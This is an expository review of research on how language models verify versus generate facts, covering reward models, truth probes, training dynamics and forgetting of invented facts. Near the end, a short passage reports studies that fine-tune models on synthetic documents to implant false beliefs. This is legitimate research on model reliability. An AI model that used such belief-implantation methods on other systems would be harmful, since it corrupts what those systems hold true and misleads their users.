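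Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study collections too large for a numbered list. For some of these, every learner must make errors forever, though the error rate can tend to zero. For any rate β above zero, they construct a collection for which a learner can hold its error rate to β but no lower. For some collections, an adversary can stop any given learner from ever producing a valid string. Breadth varies separately from the error rate, since for every β and every breadth up to one half, some collection has exactly those two values as its limits.

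Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem doesn't conflict with the minimum error rates for arbitrary facts, because the possible combinations of such facts can be too numerous to put in a numbered list. For example, if infinitely many people could each have any of 365 birthdays, no numbered list could contain every combination of dates, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

### Verifying by likelihood without generating

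The results so far concern idealised learners with unlimited time. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare judging and generating in a single language model. They build two kinds of reward model from the same starting model. Reward models score responses so that developers can train a language model towards better ones.

The explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the hidden state at the end of the response. It has the same form as a probe, except that training changes the rest of the model too. The implicit reward model scores a response *y* to a prompt *x* by how much its likelihood has risen since training began:

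r(x, y) = β × ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β is a fixed positive number. Both reward models learn from pairs of responses in which one is better, and their accuracy is the share of new pairs they rank correctly.

Earlier studies had found implicit reward models less accurate. One suggested reason was that raising a response's score also makes the model more likely to generate it, so an implicit reward model would have to learn the harder task of generating as well. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to. If the starting model's probability for every right response is multiplied by ten, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one, every right response scores exactly β ln 10 above every wrong one, because the rescaling changes all scores equally. The new model is therefore a perfect verifier, but if the starting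 model gave a right response once in a billion attempts, the new one does so at most about once in 100 million. In general, a margin of δ between right and wrong responses never requires the probability of a right response to grow by more than a factor of e^(δ/β).

This argument depends on comparing an answer's likelihood with its likelihood under the starting model. Ranking answers by likelihood alone could still fail, because a common wrong answer can remain far more probable than a rare right one. The proof shows only that such a verifier exists, not that training would find one.

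Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models on Hamiltonian cycles, using Pythia-1B, a small open model. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general unless P equals NP. Each prompt described a network with at least one such cycle, and the two responses listed its points in different orders, only one of which formed a cycle. On new networks, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. Yet the implicit model didn't generate a single correct cycle, even for the networks it had trained on. Such a model couldn't improve itself by selecting among its own answers, because none of them would be right.

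Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit model's usual weakness to its dependence on exact wording. They analyse a single training step with the hidden states held fixed. The explicit model's score for a new response rises if the response's hidden state aligns more closely with the better response's than with the worse one's, whatever words it contains. In the implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. Tokens that could fill the same place share a fixed total probability, so training the model to prefer "Yes" can lower the score of "Sure". They prove that, for one-token responses, the implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50%, while the explicit model can do better if its hidden states are well organised.

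They tested this by training four small models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2% because they nearly always preferred the wrong response. With more realistic data and six models of up to 8 billion parameters, the average accuracies were as follows.

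| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths responses from another test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit model did better when the wording changed, but after training on chat the implicit model did better on maths and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain that advantage. They also tested a reward model that asks the language model whether a response is good and uses the probability of "Yes", much like P(True), and their main conclusions about the explicit model held for it too. The implicit model's weakness therefore seems to come from scoring an answer by the probabilities of the answer's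 words, not from using outputs instead of hidden states.

### What makes one task harder

When computing time is limited, either task can be the easier one. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes a class of distributions for which a program can efficiently learn to compute the probability of any string but not to generate strings. He contrasts it with an earlier example in which generating is feasible and computing the probabilities isn't. Xiao's *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* proves more generally that if learning to classify is hard, so is learning to generate.

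A language can be easy to learn to classify but hard to learn to generate. *PAC Learning to Sample* gives a class of languages for which a program can quickly find a rule that fits any labelled examples, and can quickly sample from any rule it is given. But if a certain type of digital signature is secure, no efficient program can learn from valid examples alone to sample uniformly from an unknown language in the class. A classifier can also be accurate overall but useless for sampling when valid strings are rare. If only a thousand strings of 100 bits are valid, a classifier that rejects everything is wrong on fewer than one string in 10²⁷, but it identifies none of the strings a generator should output.

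Generation is easiest when any valid new string will do. It is harder when the output must cover the whole language or be calibrated to the frequencies in the training text. Judging is hardest when every verdict must be right and the learner has seen only valid examples. It becomes easier when the learner also sees examples labelled as invalid. Pretraining combines the harder versions of both tasks, because it requires broad, calibrated output and provides few statements labelled as false.

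## How predicting text can produce a signal for truth

Pretraining text has few labels for truth, but probes can separate true statements from false ones using the hidden states of models trained only to predict such text. This separation comes from training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that four kinds of probe sorted simple statements about animals perfectly (AUC 1.0) in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers and trained new probes, the AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.58.

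### Features learned from prediction

An early example of a classifier that arose from prediction concerned sentiment. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character. One of the 4,096 numbers, or units, in its hidden state tracked whether the text so far was favourable or hostile. A single cut-off on this unit classified 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

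The unit also affected what the model wrote. When Radford and colleagues held it at its positive extreme, the model generated favourable reviews, and at the negative extreme it generated mostly complaints. Tracking sentiment probably helped the model predict the next text, because a review that starts angrily tends to continue that way. But sentiment matters more in product reviews than in most text, so the result doesn't show that a model of general text would develop a unit for truth.

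Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, worked out when prediction should help with classification. Suppose we add "This movie is" to the end of a film review. A good language model gives "good" a higher probability if the review is favourable than if it is hostile, and does the opposite for "boring". We can then classify the review with a weighted sum of next-word probabilities, using positive weights for words like "good" and negative weights for words like "boring". Saunshi et al. call a task "natural" if such a sum solves it well without very large weights.

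Saunshi and colleagues prove that if a model's prediction loss is within ε of the best possible, a linear classifier on its predicted probabilities does almost as well on a natural task as one that uses the true probabilities. The shortfall is at most proportional to √ε, so cutting ε to a quarter halves the bound. The guarantee is weak if the words that distinguish the classes are rare, because the classifier then needs large weights. The guarantee covers the predicted probabilities and a compressed version of them, but Saunshi and colleagues link these only loosely to the model's hidden state.

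By this reasoning, a model should learn to separate true from false statements if different words tend to follow them. Some text labels claims explicitly, as when a fact-checking site quotes a claim and then calls it false. Such text is a small part of what people write, so a more general explanation has to rely on differences that appear without labels.

### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to go on to write that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second one better.

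Evidence for this comes from a collection of articles in which annotators marked whether each event mentioned certainly happened, certainly didn't, or might have. Leaving out the events that only might have happened, about 2.1% were false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

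This is weaker support than it seems, because the figures show that events that didn't happen cluster together, not that false claims do. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *MAVEN* that they are introductory sections of English Wikipedia articles. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who added the labels in *MAVEN-Fact*, told annotators to judge from the text alone, so a "false" event is one that didn't happen according to the article. An article about a cancelled concert tour could mention a dozen such events without containing a false statement.

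The hypothesis is still plausible, since some authors are far less reliable than others. Ravfogel and colleagues give stronger evidence for what would follow from the hypothesis than for the hypothesis itself. They built artificial data in which it holds by design and studied what a small model learns.

### What a truth bit is worth

Each text in the artificial data has four tokens, *x*, *y*, *x*′ and *y*′. The first and third are subjects, such as "France" and "Japan", and the others are attributes, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". Every subject *x* has one correct attribute, *g*(*x*). With probability ρ, the text is true and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the text is false and both attributes are drawn at random from the set of all attributes, *A*. The variable *T* is 1 for a true text and 0 for a false one.

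The model's input does not include *T*, but a model that has memorised the correct attributes can infer *T* almost perfectly from the first pair. "France Paris" suggests a true text, and "France Rome" suggests a false one. The only exception is a false text whose random attribute happens to be correct, which occurs in one of every |*A*| false texts on average.

Now consider predicting *y*′. A model that ignores *T* should give the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|*A*| and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/|*A*|. A model that uses *T* can give the correct attribute a probability of one in true texts and spread its probability evenly in false ones. As the number of attributes grows, the difference in average loss approaches

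H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

the binary entropy of ρ, measured in bits. It is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, its highest value, and about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

Most of the reduction in loss at ρ = 0.99 comes from the rare false texts. With 512 attributes, a model that ignores *T* gives each wrong attribute a probability of about 1 in 51,200, so its loss is 15.6 bits when one appears. A model that has recognised the text as false gives each wrong attribute a probability of 1 in 512, for a loss of 9 bits. This 6.6-bit reduction occurs in 1% of texts, so it lowers the average loss by about 0.066 bits. Slightly more confident predictions in true texts lower it by the remaining 0.014 bits.

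### How a match becomes a shorter vector

To find out how a model might compute *T*, Ravfogel and colleagues first trained a very simple one. It has a single layer, which averages contributions from all the tokens so far and adds the result to the current token's hidden state. Only the matrix that computes these contributions is learned. Each token has its own place in the hidden state for recording that the model has read it, and another for scoring it as the next token, so the researchers could read the learned matrix directly. It came to work roughly like this:

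| Token read | Change to the record of tokens read | Change to the scores for the next token |
|---|---|---|
| France | −France | +Paris |
| Paris | +France | −Paris |
| Rome | +Italy | −Rome |

In effect, the subject brings up the memorised attribute and the attribute brings up the memorised subject, with opposite signs. For "France Paris", everything cancels. For "France Rome", nothing does, and four entries are left over. If the entries in the record have sizes α₁ for the subject and α₂ for the attribute, and the entries in the scores have sizes β₁ and β₂, the squared length of the sum is greater for a false pair by

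2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

A linear probe can't yet use this difference in length. Before normalisation, the hidden state is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute, so the probe's score also splits into a subject part and an attribute part. The scores of "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" therefore have the same total as those of "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so no cut-off can put both true pairs on one side and both false pairs on the other.

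Normalisation, a standard step in these models, divides the hidden state by its length, which lets a probe detect differences in length. Suppose all four sizes are one. At the second token, the hidden state also contains two entries of size one, for the token and its position, that don't depend on truth. For a false pair, there are four leftover entries, which averaging over two tokens halves to ½ each. The squared length is therefore 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4 × (½)² = 3 for a false one. After division, the position entry is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for every true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for every false one. A probe that reads only this entry, with a cut-off of 0.65, classifies every pair correctly.

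The same arithmetic affects how confident the next prediction is. When the model reads "Japan", the score for Tokyo goes up. After "France Paris", no other attribute scores as high, because the two scores for Paris have cancelled. After "France Rome", the score for Paris remains and ties with Tokyo's. The vector is also longer, so normalisation shrinks all the scores and flattens the probabilities. The model is therefore less confident after a false statement, as it should be, but it still gives Tokyo and Paris higher probabilities than the other attributes, even though all of them are equally likely.

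### Memorising first, encoding truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all parts of a one-layer model, including its attention (which sets how much each earlier token contributes) and the vectors that represent tokens. The model had 512 subjects and attributes to learn, and ρ was 0.99. To track the truth signal, they repeatedly trained probes on the hidden states, using equal numbers of true and false texts.

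The model learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 texts, it memorised the facts. It predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of true texts, but was just as confident in false ones. The truth signal appeared abruptly after around 7,500 batches, or about a million texts. At roughly the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute a lower probability in false texts. As in the simpler model, probes did no better than guessing before normalisation and succeeded after it.

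This order makes sense, because a model can't detect that "Rome" contradicts a memorised answer until it has memorised one. It also suggests that the mechanism won't work for facts that appear too rarely in training for the model to learn, since there is no memorised answer to compare a statement with. Researchers have used fine-tuning to study the separate question of how a model's ability to judge claims changes as it learns new facts.

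The signal took longer to appear when false texts were rarer, but it still appeared when only one text in a thousand was false. Models with more layers sometimes computed the signal differently. In four of five runs with three layers, the model computed whether the first pair was true at *y* and copied the result to *x*′, where it was needed.

When every text is true, knowing *T* doesn't reduce the loss, because H₂(1) is zero. The simplified model still develops the signal, as a by-product of memorising facts, and can detect false texts even though it has never seen any. The fully trained model doesn't develop the signal, and Ravfogel and colleagues show that its attention should learn to focus only on *x*′, which discards the first pair. Their calculation doesn't explain why the signal survives once a few false texts are added, though the signal would then reduce the loss, so training would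 favour attending to the first pair. In the fully trained model, the signal therefore seems to depend on false statements in the training data.

The researchers then tested whether the result holds with ordinary words, using CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements about things such as where a person works or what language they speak. They made false versions by replacing the attribute with another of the same kind, and paired statements so that both were true or both were false. They trained small transformers, the standard design for language models, with two, five and nine layers. Again the models memorised the facts first, and by the end of training, probes on the last layer separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

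Each of these models learned a single relation, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't test whether one truth direction would work for many kinds of fact. The training data also paired statements so that their truth values matched, which is what the hypothesis assumes about real text. The runs show that co-occurring truth values are enough to produce a truth signal in realistic models, but not whether real text produces it this way.

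### False context in Llama-3-8B

If a model has learned that false statements appear together, false statements in its input should raise the probability it gives to further ones. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, which Meta had trained on ordinary text. They gave the model sentences about the language a person speaks, either all true or all false, and had it complete another. After two false sentences, it gave the correct language a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones.

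The researchers then tried to reverse the effect by changing the model's hidden states. A linear classifier could tell true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. At layer 11, the researchers calculated the average hidden state for true statements, μ_T, and for false ones, μ_F, and added 3(μ_T − μ_F) to the hidden state of every token. This method, called steering, tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

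Both results fit the hypothesis. The steering test also shows that the model's predictions depend on something along this direction, which a probe alone can't show. But the tests covered only one relation, and neither traces the behaviour to co-occurrence in the pretraining data. Language models are good at continuing whatever pattern a prompt contains, including a run of wrong answers. A model could have learned to continue such a run from many kinds of text unrelated to unreliable authors.

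### Truthful personas

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) offer an older explanation in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They suggest that models group the sources of their training text by shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and they call such a group a persona. If the BBC and the *New York Times* resemble each other and are usually right, a model can learn a truthful persona from both and apply it to topics that only one of them covers.

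Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model settles on a persona before it answers. They trained probes on the hidden states of Alpaca, a small chat model, as it read questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The probes predicted from the question alone whether the answer would be truthful. Their F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%, better than chance but far from reliable. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may instead have picked up the style of a question or a false assumption in it.

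In a second test, they fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others. The questions were unrelated, so knowing one answer shouldn't help with another, but the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic grader. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers cut the share to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't produce the gain, so practice at answering questions can't explain it.

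Part of the improvement may be specific to the test, because many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, human graders found that truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, which is well within the margin of error. The untruthful version did much worse, at 31%. The evidence that untruthfulness carries over to new questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

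The clearest support comes from an experiment on synthetic arithmetic data, in which Joshi and colleagues controlled how reliable each source was. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if "op" truly meant addition, "3 op 2" equaled 5, but some sources treated it as subtraction and gave 1. In one version of the data, some sources were reliable on nearly all operators and others on almost none. In the other version, each source was reliable on different operators, so no group of sources was truthful across operators.

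The researchers trained small transformers on each version. When the training data included a truthful group, probes predicted more accurately whether the model's next answer would be true. The model also generalized a source's reliability to an operator it had never seen that source use. Without such a group, the model gave false answers for the most reliable source, because the most similar source was wrong about that operator. The model's hidden states contained both the true and the false answer whichever source it was imitating, which suggests that it computed both and then chose between them. These sources were labeled by name, but a model of real text has to work out who is writing.

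The persona account and the co-occurrence hypothesis are compatible, because if unreliable authors write whole pages, their false statements will appear together. The accounts differ mainly in the evidence the model uses. A model can recognise a persona from style before any checkable claim appears, which could help it identify doubtful claims about which it has memorised nothing. The mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues found needs no clues from style, but it works only on memorised facts. A real model could use both, and a probe trained on ordinary text might pick up either.

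### What counts as true

In the four-token data, an attribute counts as "true" only because it follows its subject more often than any other attribute does. If 99% of the texts about France had named Rome, the model would have memorised Rome and treated Paris as the error. This hardly matters for facts such as capital cities, which most sources get right, but the same mechanism would lead the model to treat a true claim as false when the misconception is popular.

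But frequency may not be the whole explanation. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so correct solutions were no more frequent than wrong ones. He then measured how the models divided probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones his error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability.

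When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution a 59% share. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. When a single false rule produced all the errors in problems of the same type, no model preferred the correct solution, and the largest gave it a 48.8% share. In a further test with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell from 55% to 43% when the model could learn which false answer to expect.

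Comparing the correct solution with only the one error in the training text makes the model look right in 87% of cases, because a model that can't predict which error will appear divides its probability among many. By the stricter measure, the preference for truth is small. The contrast also has an exception, since the model slightly preferred the truth to one false rule of a different design.

Krestnikov measured output probabilities and didn't use probes, but his results suggest that prediction favours whatever is easiest to predict. Correct answers are often easier to predict because they follow rules and agree with one another, while mistakes vary. A consistent falsehood, such as a shared myth, is also easy to predict. A signal learned from prediction could therefore reflect how well a statement fits with the rest of the training text, which usually agrees with the truth but not always.

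### Truth signals during pretraining

If the two-phase account applies to real models, checkpoints saved during pretraining should show the model learning facts before it develops the truth signal. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this order in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints. They gave the model prompts made of several CounterFact statements and had it complete the last one. The statements before it, which served as context, were either all true or all false. They also trained probes to classify the context as true or false.

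| Training step | Last word predicted correctly | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The third column gives the increase in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. All three measures begin to rise between steps 1,000 and 3,000. The truth signal then grows more slowly than the model's knowledge of the facts, but the two phases overlap almost entirely. The researchers suggest that they overlap because training keeps introducing new facts to a real model. The probe figures are noisy, since the untrained model scored 0.38 when it should have scored about 0.5.

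The mechanism also seems to differ in Pythia. The separation builds up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no sign that normalisation creates it. They present the mechanism in their small model as one way a truth signal can arise, and expect large models to have others.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured the signal during the pretraining of OLMo-3, a more recent open model. They used pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps", and trained each probe on up to a million labelled statements. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the probes' AUC rose from 0.71 after 10,000 steps to 0.85 at the end of the main stage of pretraining, and was 0.89 in the released base model. For the 32-billion-parameter version, it rose from 0.82 after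 15,000 steps to 0.90 at the end of the main stage, and was 0.93 in the released base model.

These curves can't separate the two phases, because a probe can fail either when the model hasn't learned a fact or when it has learned the fact but doesn't encode whether a statement agrees with it. Some of the score may also come from plausibility. A French-sounding name makes a French birthplace more likely, and a probe trained on a million examples could use that correlation even if the model had learned nothing about the person.

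Behaviour during pretraining is much less steady. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted checkpoints of OLMo-3 with a list of obviously true or obviously false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, each labelled "True" or "False". They then tested the checkpoints on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had learned to label claims by whether they sound true would get these wrong.

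The checkpoints switched back and forth between the two ways of labelling, even late in pretraining, while their scores on standard tests stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general methods compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which prevails. This needn't conflict with the smooth curves from probes, because Wu and Wei tested only a handful of checkpoints and trained a new probe for each. The hidden states could also contain a truth signal throughout, even if the model only sometimes uses it to continue the list.

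Post-training seems to change the signal only slightly. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the truth directions in base models and their post-trained versions were very similar. Wu and Wei measured a small improvement in OLMo-3, from 0.89 to 0.90 in the smaller model and from 0.93 to 0.94 in the larger one.

A model can contain a truth signal without using it to answer a direct question. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested base models on negated statements about geography. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, another open model, probes separated true from false perfectly, but both models answered "False" almost every time. Small differences in their answers' probabilities tracked truth weakly in OLMo 2 and ran in the wrong direction in Apertus. Two other base models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, judged the same statements perfectly. In the four-token experiments, the signal and its use appeared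 together, because the model reduces its loss only by using the signal to predict the next attribute. Pretraining likewise rewards a model for using a truth signal when continuing a text, but trains it much less to say whether a statement is true.

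## Judging and answering as a model learns and updates facts

Nobody can count how often a particular fact came up during a large model's pretraining, so it is hard to tell how much exposure a model needs to judge or state that fact. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on invented facts. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they tested whether the models could state each fact and whether they could judge it.

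### A cure for an invented disease

The facts belong to six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. Each category has 25 facts, and each fact appears in ten differently worded sentences, for 1,500 sentences in all. One fact is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease.

The researchers trained two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters. All eight models had already gone through post-training, so they could answer questions, but the new training data contained only the sentences and no questions.

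To test generation, the researchers asked the models "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" To test verification, they showed the models a question with a proposed answer. One prompt asked whether the answer was correct and another whether it was incorrect, so that a model couldn't do well by always agreeing. The models had to write out their reasoning before each answer.

### Scoring the two abilities

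Generation utility, U_G, is the average probability that the model gives the right answer. Verification utility depends on α, the share of proposed answers that are wrong:

U_V = (1 − α) × P(accept a right answer) + α × P(reject a wrong answer).

The corrected version subtracts the score for always giving the likelier verdict:

U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α).

The correction matters most when wrong answers are rare. If one in ten proposed scores is wrong, GPT 5.4's verdicts on basketball games from around 2013 give U_V = 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.81. In that setting, a user would be less accurate following the model's verdicts than believing every score, which would be right 90% of the time.

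When half the proposed answers are wrong, U′_V can't exceed 0.5, so it must be doubled to be comparable with U_G. For those games, GPT 5.4 then scores 0.68 for judging and 0.50 for producing the score, which reduces the raw 34-point gap to 18 points.

### Learning to judge before learning to answer

All eight models learned to verify the invented facts before they could generate them. For a while, verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero. The gap closed with more training, and closed faster in the larger models, but it never closed in the smallest Phi-4 model. Verification came before generation in nearly every category.

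In the four-token experiments on truth signals, by contrast, small models could state the facts long before they encoded whether a claim was true. But those models were trained from scratch, while these eight could already judge claims in general and only had to learn about new names.

The training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed. The loss is an average over every token in the training sentences, so it doesn't measure performance on either kind of question. It also has no threshold at which an answer becomes right. If the probability of the right name rises from 0.1% to 10%, the loss on that name falls by 6.6 bits, but the model will usually still output something else. A rise from 40% to 60% lowers the loss by only 0.6 bits but can change the model's most likely answer from wrong to right.

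The verification test was fairly easy. The wrong pairings that Davidson and colleagues describe join an invented name to a real one, such as Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria. The models rejected these about as well before training as after it, so training taught them to accept the trained pairs, which they could do by recognising that the two names had appeared together. A harder test would pair Hoibalbali with a different invented disease from the training data. The researchers avoided such pairs because, they argue, whether an imaginary drug also cures another imaginary disease has no definite answer.

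The yes/no question also contains both the name of the disease and "Hoibalbali", which might help the model recall a training sentence while it reasons. To generate the answer, the model has to produce "Hoibalbali" token by token from the name of the disease alone.

Generation could also lag because a model has stored a fact but can't retrieve it in response to a particular kind of question. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained small models on invented capitals, written only as statements. One model, Pythia-410M, then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time but never got "- Capital of X:" right, even with four times as much training. Another copy first practised five ways of asking about other capitals, then learned the new ones from the same statements. It got 97.7% right in the second format.

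The first copy had nevertheless stored the capitals. When the researchers transferred the hidden state just before the answer from the successful prompt to the failing one, accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. Jang and colleagues did not test verification. The problem was probably milder for Davidson's models because they had seen many questions during post-training. But a low generation score can understate what a model has stored.

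Training on both formats may remove most of the gap between judging and answering. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) describes a model trained on invented biographies and on open and yes/no questions about them. After one epoch, it answered 109 of 119 open questions correctly (92%) and 244 of 261 yes/no questions (93%). Judging was slightly behind after correcting for guessing, assuming that guessing gets half the yes/no questions right. These questions came from the training set, and the first test came after a full epoch, so it could have missed an earlier gap.

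Davidson and colleagues also added their facts after pretraining, in short sentences that each stated a whole fact. They think this resembles the late stages of pretraining that many developers now use, but acknowledge that nobody has tested the order directly at the scale of pretraining.

### Forgetting how to answer

In the next phase, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of real facts from Wikipedia, starting 0, 3, 6 or 12 epochs after the models had learned the invented facts. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher point in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts. The loss on the original sentences rose as generation fell, but kept rising after verification had levelled off.

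Part of this difference comes from how the questions are scored, since a model that has forgotten everything still gets about half the yes/no questions right by guessing. There are also fewer ways to fail a yes/no question. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions. Its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts barely changed.

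Chen and colleagues then examined 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned one had not. In 77.3% of them, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered the correct answer to 90% of the 300 questions. Most of that apparent forgetting was therefore a change in how the model wrote its answers. This explanation fits the Davidson results less well, because the program that graded those answers looked for the right name anywhere in them.

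A model's weights may still contain a fact that the model can't produce at all. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies that overlapped only with B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

The collapse happens because the hidden states for different facts share a common component. Learning the new facts shifts all these states in the same direction, towards the new answers, so the model predicts those instead of A's answers. But the hidden states for A's facts keep nearly the same positions relative to one another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the common shift makes them harder to predict, and further training reverses it.

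Palit and colleagues eliminated the collapse by subtracting the shift. In a simplified version of their model, when recall was at its lowest, the right answer still ranked first among A's possible answers for most of A's facts. A test that compared only those answers would have found little forgetting. This could explain why verification survives better, although they didn't ask the model to judge claims.

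In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) found traces of forgotten facts in Qwen3-4B after training it on twenty invented facts, one after another. When the training data for each fact repeated a single statement, the model by the end answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. A further experiment showed that whether the model remembered an earlier fact depended on how the later facts were trained, not on how the earlier one was.

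In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, but a plain statement of that fact had kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it gained when the model first learned it. Many of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. The retained log-probability is only weak evidence that the model could still judge the facts, because O'Neill and colleagues didn't compare true statements with false ones about the same subjects.

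### Accepting the old answer and the new one

In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence with a new answer and continued training. The models then gave the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked to judge, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that the old answer is never described as wrong in the new sentences.

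Accepting both answers isn't always a mistake. A disease can have two cures, so learning of another cure for Axzazari is no reason to reject Hoibalbali. Accepting both is more clearly a mistake when only one answer can be right at a time, as with the holder of an office, but the researchers don't report the two cases separately.

Telling the model that the old answer is wrong may not be enough. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that fine-tuning a model on documents that flag a claim as false can make it treat the claim as true. One false claim they tested was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. They also added specific corrections, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, but the models still expressed the false claims 39.9% of the time on average, according to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings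 that they're false*.

Retracted scientific papers may have a similar effect. In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one of the researchers recalled rough early tests in which models repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about its topic, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. This evidence is anecdotal, and the models may have been trained on copies of the papers from before the retraction.

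More extensive training can change a model's judgements as well as its answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. When the claim was plausible, the model usually failed to spot the error in a text that repeated it. The model's judgement was harder to change when the claim was blatantly false. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

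### Prices, scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues also tested three sizes each of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. They couldn't control what these models had read, so they chose facts that get different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. They kept the wrong versions close to the truth by changing index values by up to 2%, basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five lottery numbers.

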